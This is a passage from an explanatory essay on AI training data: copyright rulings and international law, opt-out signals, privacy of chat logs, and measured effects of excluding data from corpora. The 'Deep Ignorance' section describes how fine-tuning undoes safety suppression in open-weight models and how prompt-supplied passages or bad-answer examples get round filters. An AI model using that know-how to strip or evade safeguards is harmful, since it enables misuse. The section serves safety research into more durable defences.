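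Ross also relied on earlier cases that had allowed copying by new technologies. According to Brinsa, the court distinguished Google Books, which had scanned whole libraries, because its search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books. In the software cases, programmers had to copy code to make their own programs work with it. The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," and Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker.

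Ross said it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, far more than the 2,243 in the ruling, presumably because it includes headnotes still in dispute. The court treated each headnote as a complete work and found Ross had taken more than it needed. Bibas had counted the amount taken in Ross's favour because the public never saw the copies. The market factor was easier to decide, since Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and some law firms had switched to it.

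### How far does the Ross ruling reach?

Rights holders think that if a court judges the finished product rather than the training, a newspaper can argue that a chatbot that answers questions about the news serves the same purpose as the newspaper. Kevin Madigan (2026) takes this view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. A brief from the AI Coalition for Data Integrity, joined by a screenwriters' union, had urged the court to go further and recognise market dilution and harm to the market for training licences.

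Mills reports that the court adopted a rule that training isn't fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Brinsa, in a more detailed account, says the court found market harm because Ross tried to replace Westlaw. A licensing rule would affect nearly every developer, while direct substitution is harder to show for a system that also writes code and translates letters.

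Supporters of fair use think the court was wrong even about Ross. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect a sentence when there are very few ways to express its idea. For example, there may be only a few ways to summarise a legal rule accurately. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, had filed a brief for Ross together with library associations and the Internet Archive.

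The same court had favoured fair use in April 2026 in a case about UpCodes, a website that posts copies of building standards that governments have written into law. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* explains that people should be able to read the laws that bind them without paying, but warns that this reasoning doesn't establish that commercial AI training is fair use. The two decisions suggest that the court cares more about the purpose of copying than about the technology.

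Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that the company requested an extension to 3 November. Ross then argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. No decision on rehearing had been reported by early December.

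Authors, news organisations and music companies have filed dozens of other suits over generative AI. Lawyers expect to test the Ross reasoning in those suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. But the ruling binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Many of the largest cases are in California and New York, where judges need not follow it.

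### When does an output infringe?

A model's answers can infringe copyright even if its training was lawful. Anyone may use facts, ideas and general styles, so a new detective story in a terse style is usually legal, but one that repeats several pages of an existing story usually isn't.

How often models can do this depends heavily on the text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether open models had memorised books by measuring the probability of an exact 50-token continuation. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave the original continuation a probability above one half. To reach that level, the model must give the correct next token an average probability of about

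$$0.5^{1/50} \approx 0.986$$

The model had memorised most other books far less well. In the Meta case, the plaintiffs' own expert could not get Llama to output more than 50 words from any of their own books. Famous novels appear many times on the web, in quotations and pirated copies, which makes memorisation more likely.

Courts also disagree about whether a model's weights are themselves a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich answered this differently within a week. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion, the London judge held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the photographs. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over nine songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce. The court held that the model contained the lyrics, even though nobody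 could find them there as ordinary text.

If weights can contain copies, a company that offers a model for download may infringe copyright wherever people download it, including in countries where no training took place. The evidence from Harry Potter supports the Munich view for heavily memorised texts. The London view seems more accurate for a photograph that barely affected the weights and that no prompt can recover.

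### Europe's right to opt out

The European Union decided this question in law before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Its 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works to which they have lawful access, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 extends the permission to anyone, including companies, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the owner must reserve the right in an appropriate way, such as with a machine-readable notice.

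European and American law therefore have different defaults. A European developer may normally train on a lawfully accessible page until its owner objects, and needs a licence after a valid objection. An American developer may be able to rely on fair use even if the owner objects, but can't be sure until a court has weighed the fair use factors. The Munich court also held that the mining exception covers analysis but not memorising whole lyrics, so a developer whose model can repeat its training text may lose the exception's protection.

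Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs, and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

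The Commission's template for the summary requires companies to name the large public datasets they used and to say whether they trained on users' conversations. For text they scraped themselves, they must list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. A newspaper can use this list to find out whether a developer took a lot from its site. A novelist whose book was taken from a large collection usually can't confirm this from the summary, because it doesn't list individual works.

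The Act's preamble states that the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. Otherwise, a company could train in a country with looser rules and then sell the model in Europe. It is uncertain how far courts will accept this, because a country's copyright law normally applies only within its borders and a preamble isn't binding in the way an article is.

### Britain, Japan and South Korea

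British law is stricter for companies. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Musicians and authors campaigned against it, and ministers later dropped their preference for it. The London judge never ruled on whether training Stable Diffusion was legal, because Getty abandoned that claim for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

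Japan gives developers much more freedom. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use a work for purposes such as data analysis when the aim is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Commercial companies can use this exception, and it gives copyright owners no general right to opt out. It doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The agency also warns that the exception may not cover training a model specifically to reproduce the creative expression in certain works.

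South Korea has no copyright exception specifically for data mining. Article 35-5 of its Copyright Act is a general fair use clause with four factors much like the American ones, so developers face similar uncertainty. The country's three main broadcasters sued the internet company Naver in 2025 for training AI on their news. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates AI systems but doesn't settle whether developers may train on copyrighted work.

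### Why opt-out signals bind weakly

The most common way for a website's owner to refuse training is a robots.txt file, a short text file placed at the site's main address. Crawlers are programs that download pages automatically, and those that follow the convention read this file before downloading anything else. To keep out OpenAI's training crawler, the owner names GPTBot on one line and bars it from the whole site on the next.

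A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. The technical standard, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2022, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". American law forbids breaking digital locks, and the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI bypassed a technical protection when it ignored robots.txt files. In December 2025 a New York judge held that the files are requests rather than locks, comparing them to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers also claimed circumvention of technological protection when they sued Anthropic in October 2026.

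The file also applies to a website rather than to a work, so a newspaper can block crawlers from its own site but not from a forum where a reader has pasted an article. Photographers often don't control the sites that display their pictures. An owner who adds the file today can't withdraw pages that Common Crawl archived ten years ago. Each new company may use a crawler with a new name, so the owner has to keep the list of blocked crawlers up to date. Blocking a crawler that also serves a search engine can cost the site visitors.

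European law gives these signals more force, because a developer who ignores a valid reservation loses the mining exception. But the reservation must be machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that assembled links to billions of images, and relied on an agency's terms of use, which said in ordinary English that automated programs were banned. A Hamburg appeals court held in December 2025 that such wording was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. A court could decide differently about a crawler run by a company whose own models can read English.

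Many website owners are opting out. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined the sites behind C4, a widely used web corpus. Within about a year, robots.txt files came to fully restrict more than 5% of its tokens, and more than 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of use restricted 45% of the corpus. Many terms conflicted with the same site's robots.txt file, so a developer who wanted to respect the owner's wishes couldn't always tell what they were.

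Some website owners now enforce their refusal. Since July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of websites, has offered to block known AI crawlers by default and to charge them for access. Blocking works better than a notice, though a crawler can evade it by posing as an ordinary visitor.

### Personal data and private conversations

A person can be the subject of a text without owning any rights in it. For example, a local newspaper owns its report of a divorce and could license the report to an AI company without asking the couple. Privacy law protects people's interests in what is written about them, which copyright does not cover.

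The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data even when they are public. A developer needs a legal basis for using them, and asking everyone named on the web for consent is impossible. Companies therefore usually claim a legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this can be a valid basis for AI training. The company must have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and show that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its interest. The board says it matters whether people could have expected this use when they posted.

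In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. Meta had told users in advance and let them object. Those measures are less helpful to people who appear in someone else's post. Someone in a friend's photograph may not know it exists, and may not have an account.

The right to have data erased is also difficult to apply to a trained model. A company can delete a page from its corpus, but the page has already influenced the model's weights, and its effect is mixed with those of billions of other pages. Retraining the model without that page would cost far more than any single request could justify. Companies can block answers about a named person, but this hides the information without removing it from the weights.

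The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's privacy act gives residents rights over their data but exempts much lawfully public information. American developers therefore face few privacy limits on scraping the open web.

Chatbot conversations are more sensitive than public posts, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post. These conversations are also valuable for training, since they show what users want and where a model fails. OpenAI trains on chats from its consumer services unless the user switches this off, but it doesn't use business customers' data by default. Anthropic started training on consumer chats in 2025. It asked users to choose, with the switch already set to allow training. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years instead of 30 days. Many people don't change such settings, so the default affects whose chats are used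 more than the right to refuse does. Chats can also contain private information about people who weren't asked, such as a colleague's illness or a partner's secrets.

Even users who refuse to let a developer train on their conversations don't fully control what happens to them. In the copyright suit by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the publishers could look for copied articles. The judges considered the privacy protections sufficient, though what people describe often identifies them.

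A company can also fail and sell its users' data. The companion service Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot, November 2026). Many users had treated its characters as friends or romantic partners. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of users under 18 (Character.AI, December 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*).

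American bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data, a sale must either comply with the policy or get a court's approval after an independent privacy official has had the chance to examine the sale. But many policies permit a transfer when the business changes owners. Permission to keep the chats to continue a service also doesn't automatically include permission to train another model on them, and users have a much stronger reason to object to training than to a change of owner.

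### What do developers owe the people behind the data?

A court ruling on whether training is legal does not settle whether it is fair, though people on both sides often argue as if it did. One position is that creators deserve to be asked and paid. A novelist who publishes a book invites people to read it, but has not agreed to help a company build a product that it expects to profit from and that may compete with the novelist's next book. Payment would also help fund new writing, which later models will depend on.

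Developers do buy some licences. In 2024 HarperCollins offered certain authors a three-year deal with an AI company at $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. Small contributions are much harder to pay for. After removing duplicates, the Olmo team had 9.7 billion documents. If a developer divided $1 billion equally among them, each would earn about ten cents, probably less than the cost of finding its owner. Licence fees can also fail to reach the people who did the writing. Reddit has sold access to its forums for tens of millions of dollars a year, and the members who wrote the posts receive none of it.

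The opposing view is that learning from published work should require no permission. Anyone may read a library book, absorb its facts and methods, and write a competing book without paying the author. If machines needed permission to do the same, copyright owners could control the use of facts they don't own. Only the richest companies could afford the licences, which would shut out universities and small developers. This is one reason library groups sided with Ross, although they have no stake in AI companies' profits.

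But this freedom was harmless to authors because human learning is limited. A person needs years to read 1,000 novels and can then write perhaps one a year. It is also unclear whether a freedom meant for human minds extends to companies. Defenders can answer that the freedom belongs to the people who use the model, such as a student who gets an explanation of a textbook she couldn't buy. That answer is strong when the model provides facts and explanations, but weaker when it produces cheap imitations of a living illustrator's work.

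On a third view, the human record is a common inheritance. A model's abilities come from millions of ordinary writers, many of them dead or anonymous, and from a language that nobody invented alone. Removing any one page would make almost no difference, so writers paid according to each page's effect would receive almost nothing, even though the whole record is worth a great deal. Thomas Paine made a similar argument about land in 1797. He thought the earth belonged to everyone and proposed that landowners pay into a fund that would give every person a sum of money at 21. AI developers could repay the public through a tax, a public share in their companies or free access to their models. Many European countries already charge a levy on copying devices and distribute the money to creators through collecting societies.

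A common return would not satisfy someone who wants to refuse. A slightly larger public budget does not compensate a woman whose messages about an abusive marriage ended up in a corpus. A common return could also spread money thinly over people who wrote nothing, while working illustrators lose their income.

These positions fit different parts of a corpus. Consent matters most for private conversations, while payment matters most for recent commercial work that a model could replace. The case for a common return is strongest for contributions that are too old, anonymous or small to license. The hardest problem with a common return is dividing it between countries. The data comes from all over the world, but the companies that profit from it are mostly in the United States and China. A tax in either country would pay nothing to a Kenyan journalist or the members of an Indonesian forum unless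 its government agreed to share the revenue.

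## What does leaving data out do to the resulting system?

Developers may leave text out of a training corpus because its owner refused permission, because it would give the model dangerous knowledge, or because they find it offensive or badly written. Researchers can measure the effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with the text and one without it. Removing some text also increases the share of what remains, so blogs and company websites carry more weight in a corpus without newspapers.

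### Which websites have closed?

*Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre and colleagues, found that news sites accounted for much of the rapid rise in restrictions on AI crawlers. Among the sites that contributed the most text to three large web corpora, the share of news text from sites that fully barred at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from 3% in 2023 to nearly 45% in April 2024. Forums and social media sites restricted them quickly too.

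Sites that depend on visitors have the strongest reason to block crawlers. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 pages per visitor and Anthropic's 73,000. A newspaper that sells advertising loses from this, but a shop or a campaign group may gain if a chatbot repeats its message. Longpre and colleagues therefore expected corpora to shift from news and forums towards online shops and the websites of organisations.

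More recent counts show a similar pattern. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of newspaper sites list at least one AI crawler to keep out, compared with 30% of retailers and 22% of wellness sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025, while 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes research in which new restrictions surged and then grew more slowly, while a small but growing number of sites invited AI crawlers in.

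The sites that stay open may also be less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) finds that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file bar at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Suppose a corpus contains 900 pages from reputable sites and 100 from misinformation sites, and a developer drops every site that bars any AI crawler. If the sites are all the same size, 360 pages from reputable sites and 91 from misinformation sites remain, so the share from misinformation sites rises from 10% to about 20%.

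A real developer would lose fewer reputable pages than this, because many sites bar only some crawlers. Some news outlets also let in companies that have bought a licence, so developers that can't afford licences would end up with the least news.

### What does it cost to respect refusals?

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025. The collection lost 8% of its tokens. The share of news and of science and technology fell, the share of personal blogs rose, and the rest of the mixture hardly changed.

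The team then trained two models with 1.5 billion weights, one on each version. Their average scores on ten general tests were 42.5% with the full collection and 42.8% without the closed sites. The second model's lead comes entirely from one test, on which guessing scores 50%. On the other nine, it averaged about 0.3 points lower, which is still close to no difference. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

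Other sites often repeat what the closed ones published, which probably explains much of this result. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* page. After the team removed the closed sites, 0.267% still did, a drop of only about a quarter. A model's ability to discuss a newspaper's reporting therefore doesn't prove that its developer ignored the newspaper's robots.txt file.

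Medicine was an exception. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the closed sites and trained it on another 100 billion. When they put the closed medical sites back for this last stage, its score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on health and science claims. Putting news sites back did not improve its answers to questions based on Reuters articles. A few publishers hold much of the specialised medical text, and fewer other sites repeat it.

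The Swiss model Apertus applied the same rule at a much larger scale. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team checked the robots.txt files of the largest sites in January 2025 and removed blocked pages from archives going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the multilingual text. The rule matters because many owners refuse after their pages have been collected. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) finds 353,000 robots.txt files that mention Common Crawl's crawler among sites whose pages were already in its archive.

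| Base model | Weights | General language tests | Factual knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8 billion | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 69.8% | 72.5% |

The smaller Apertus beat the Llama model of its size, but the larger one fell well behind on facts. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion weights raised Apertus's score on the factual tests by 2.0 points and Llama's by 13.5. A larger model can learn rarer facts, so the missing sites may have hurt the larger Apertus more. But the team also lacked time to work out how the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the weights, should depend on a model's size, and about 40% of the Apertus corpus was in languages other than English. The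 comparison can't separate these possible causes. The experiment by Fan and colleagues can isolate the effect of refusals, but only for small models.

Apertus also leaves out individual tokens. To stop the model from memorising passages word for word, the training program ignored about 2% of the tokens when it computed the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

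Here *m* is 0 for an ignored token and 1 for any other. A passage of 500 tokens contains about ten that the model has never practised predicting. If it guesses each of these correctly 30% of the time, the chance of reproducing the whole passage is at most 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000. In tests with old books, the method strongly suppressed word-for-word copying, even of passages the model had seen 128 times. The model can still learn the content, so the method would satisfy an owner who is worried about copying but not one who objects to training.

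### Learning only from openly licensed text

Most people who write online never say whether AI companies may use their work. Under an opt-out rule, companies may use it unless the owner objects. A stricter rule allows only text that nobody owns or that its owner has licensed for any use.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) followed the stricter rule in *The Common Pile v0.1* and collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. The text includes research papers, patents, court opinions, British parliamentary debates, books published before 1929, program code and transcripts of more than a million videos. They left out sources with doubtful licence labels, because people often repost a protected work under a free licence that they have no right to grant. They also avoided AI-written text, because it is unclear who may license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

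The team trained two models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, beat older models of the same size and training length, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at academic questions and programming, but lagged on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday scenes and physical objects. Kandpal and colleagues point out that their collection has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports, which helps most with HellaSwag. Requiring a licence removed most blogs, because few bloggers attach one, whereas respecting opt-outs increased their share.

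The amount of openly licensed text is also a problem. To train the second Comma model on two trillion tokens, the team repeated the same data mixture, so some sources appeared up to 16 times. The model still matched Llama 2 and other models trained on the same number of tokens. Qwen3 8B, trained on 18 times as many tokens, outperformed it on most tests. Nobody has yet shown that openly licensed text alone could support a leading system.

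A model trained this way would learn mostly from text written by institutions and experts. Its training data would include a lot of writing by judges and patent lawyers but little by people describing a bad day at work. The model would also learn some of the same moral assumptions as vintage models from the old books in its data.

### Can ignorance make a model safer?

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data gives more lasting protection. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

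A program first looked for documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version of the filter removed all of them, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents and included a lot of harmless biology. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The team tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about background knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to such threats. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also ran a second test in which the model judged each answer separately, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

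The filtered models also resisted retraining. Earlier defences try to suppress knowledge after pretraining, and attackers can usually undo them within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models still showed little of the knowledge after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the best suppression methods, but it had no such effect on the filtered models. Suppression leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, while a filtered model has to learn it from the beginning.

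When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models still used it well. Adding a suppression method prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a helpful passage together. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very much, because someone who can run a hundred can cheaply run thousands more. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle for an attacker. The text collection and test questions used in the study cover three fields and cost an earlier team over $200,000 to make.

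The team also tried teaching models false information about the subject, hoping this would protect them further. It did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

A much more capable system might work out some of what its developers had removed. This seems most likely in mathematics, where a system can derive a missing theorem from others. Facts that scientists learned only by experiment are harder to derive, so filtering should work better for them, but a system with internet access could still look up anything public. Filtering also deprives legitimate researchers of help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing knowledge.

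### Removing toxic text

Developers commonly remove insults, threats and slurs from training data so that a model won't repeat them. Li, Chen and colleagues found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that this can make a model harder to correct. They trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of C4, a dataset with little toxic text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse.

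The researchers then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. The table gives the toxicity of the models' continuations of prompts about minority groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Trained on clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
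| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it, as expected. After each kind of correction, it was less toxic. With steering, the benefit peaked when about 10% of the training text was toxic, and the researchers do not recommend 25%, the highest proportion they tried.

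Li and colleagues explain this by the way networks store concepts. A network represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other, where each *v* is a direction of length 1:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for a harmless concept. Pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from the harmless concept, which damages unrelated abilities. In a tiny test network, a rare pattern became less entangled with others as the researchers added more examples of it. In the language models, adding toxic text made toxicity easier to detect from internal activity, but only by about one percentage point on average.

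Strong steering gave the model trained with toxic text the lowest toxicity score in the table, but it also raised that model's prediction loss from 2.62 to 3.23, a larger rise than in the clean model. The result for weak steering is more convincing, because it brought toxicity down to 16.3 with a loss of 2.65, while the clean model reached only 19.8 under strong steering, with a loss of 2.88. The models were small, and almost all the toxic text came from one forum. The toxic text also gave little protection without steering. Adversarial prompts got harmful answers from that model 82% of the time, compared with 80% for the clean model.

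### Whose writing do filters discard?

C4's makers cleaned it partly by discarding every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that this filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in white-aligned English. These figures are approximate because a program estimated each document's dialect from its words. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, though many of those pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

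Developers still have a good reason to filter for quality. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that quality filters improved models significantly even when they removed more than a tenth of the text. But a model's average score can rise while its results get worse for some users. If a filter makes a model one point more accurate for 99% of users and 20 points less accurate for the other 1%, the average rises by about 0.8 points. A developer would need separate tests for each dialect and subject to notice the loss.

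Percentage thresholds are also crude, because they remove the same share of documents from a language with little online abuse as from one with a lot. The Apertus team removed the 5% of web documents that a classifier scored as most toxic in each of nine languages. It did not apply this filter to smaller languages because it had too little text in them to spare.

Developers' tastes can also differ from users'. Longpre and colleagues compared the largest sites in C4 with a set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sexual role-play made up 12% of the conversations, while under 1% of the sites had explicit or otherwise sensitive content. More than 30% of the conversations asked for creative writing, which was also scarce on those sites. The users reached ChatGPT through a technical website, so they may not be typical. But users may still raise sexual subjects with a model whose developer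 removed sexual text, and that model may be less able to tell a question about sexual health from pornography.

### Knowing how and being willing

Leaving text out gave lasting protection in the biology experiment but made toxicity harder to correct. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the first case concerned knowledge and the second a tendency to behave in some way. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that has never learned them can't state them. Being rude requires no precise knowledge, so a model trained without the rudest pages can still insult someone. The researchers also examined models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content in general. These models were not consistently harder to retrain, and examples of bad answers in the prompt could lead them to give more.

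The test with a passage in the prompt distinguishes a model that lacks the facts from one that refuses to use them. The filtered model answered as readily as before once the prompt supplied the missing facts, so filtering had removed information without making the model more likely to refuse.

A person can misuse a model only if it is capable of helping and complies with the request. Anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to comply, so for published models, leaving out the relevant knowledge offers better protection than training the model to refuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also monitor its use and train it to refuse, so the company has less reason to accept gaps in the model's knowledge.

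Most filters affect both what a model knows and how it tends to behave, whatever their purpose. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* finds that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxicity. Such a model would be a poor moderator and might miss an insult in a sentence a user asked it to translate. Filtering out text about misbehaving AIs raises the same problem, because such text may set a bad example but also helps a model reason about AI safety.

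### Who decides, and who can check?

Website owners decide whether to close their sites to crawlers, usually for commercial reasons, and developers decide whether to respect those restrictions. The developers' data teams then choose filters and thresholds, often using other AI models. In the biology experiment, for instance, Meta's Llama 3.3 generated the list of terms. A choice for one corpus can affect many later models, as C4's list of forbidden words did.

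The public rarely has a say in what data a model learns from. The Apertus team asked 163 Swiss residents about the principles its chatbot should follow, and on average 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed with each one. But the survey didn't cover the choice of training data.

Outsiders usually can't examine the choices either. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had said they filtered harmful content from their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Hernández-Cano and colleagues add that companies that publish a model's weights often reveal little about its data beyond the number of tokens. Apertus, Comma and Olmo 3 are exceptions, since their developers published the data or the programs needed to recreate it.

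Disclosing everything that some filters remove could be dangerous, because a list of hazardous documents would help anyone looking for them. O'Brien and colleagues kept their dataset of filtered text private for this reason, but they published the models trained with and without the filter so that other researchers could measure its effect. A commercial developer could do the same with a pair of small models, and could report how much each filter removed by language, dialect and subject. Readers could then check whether a safety filter had also removed most of a language's medical writing, without seeing any dangerous text.
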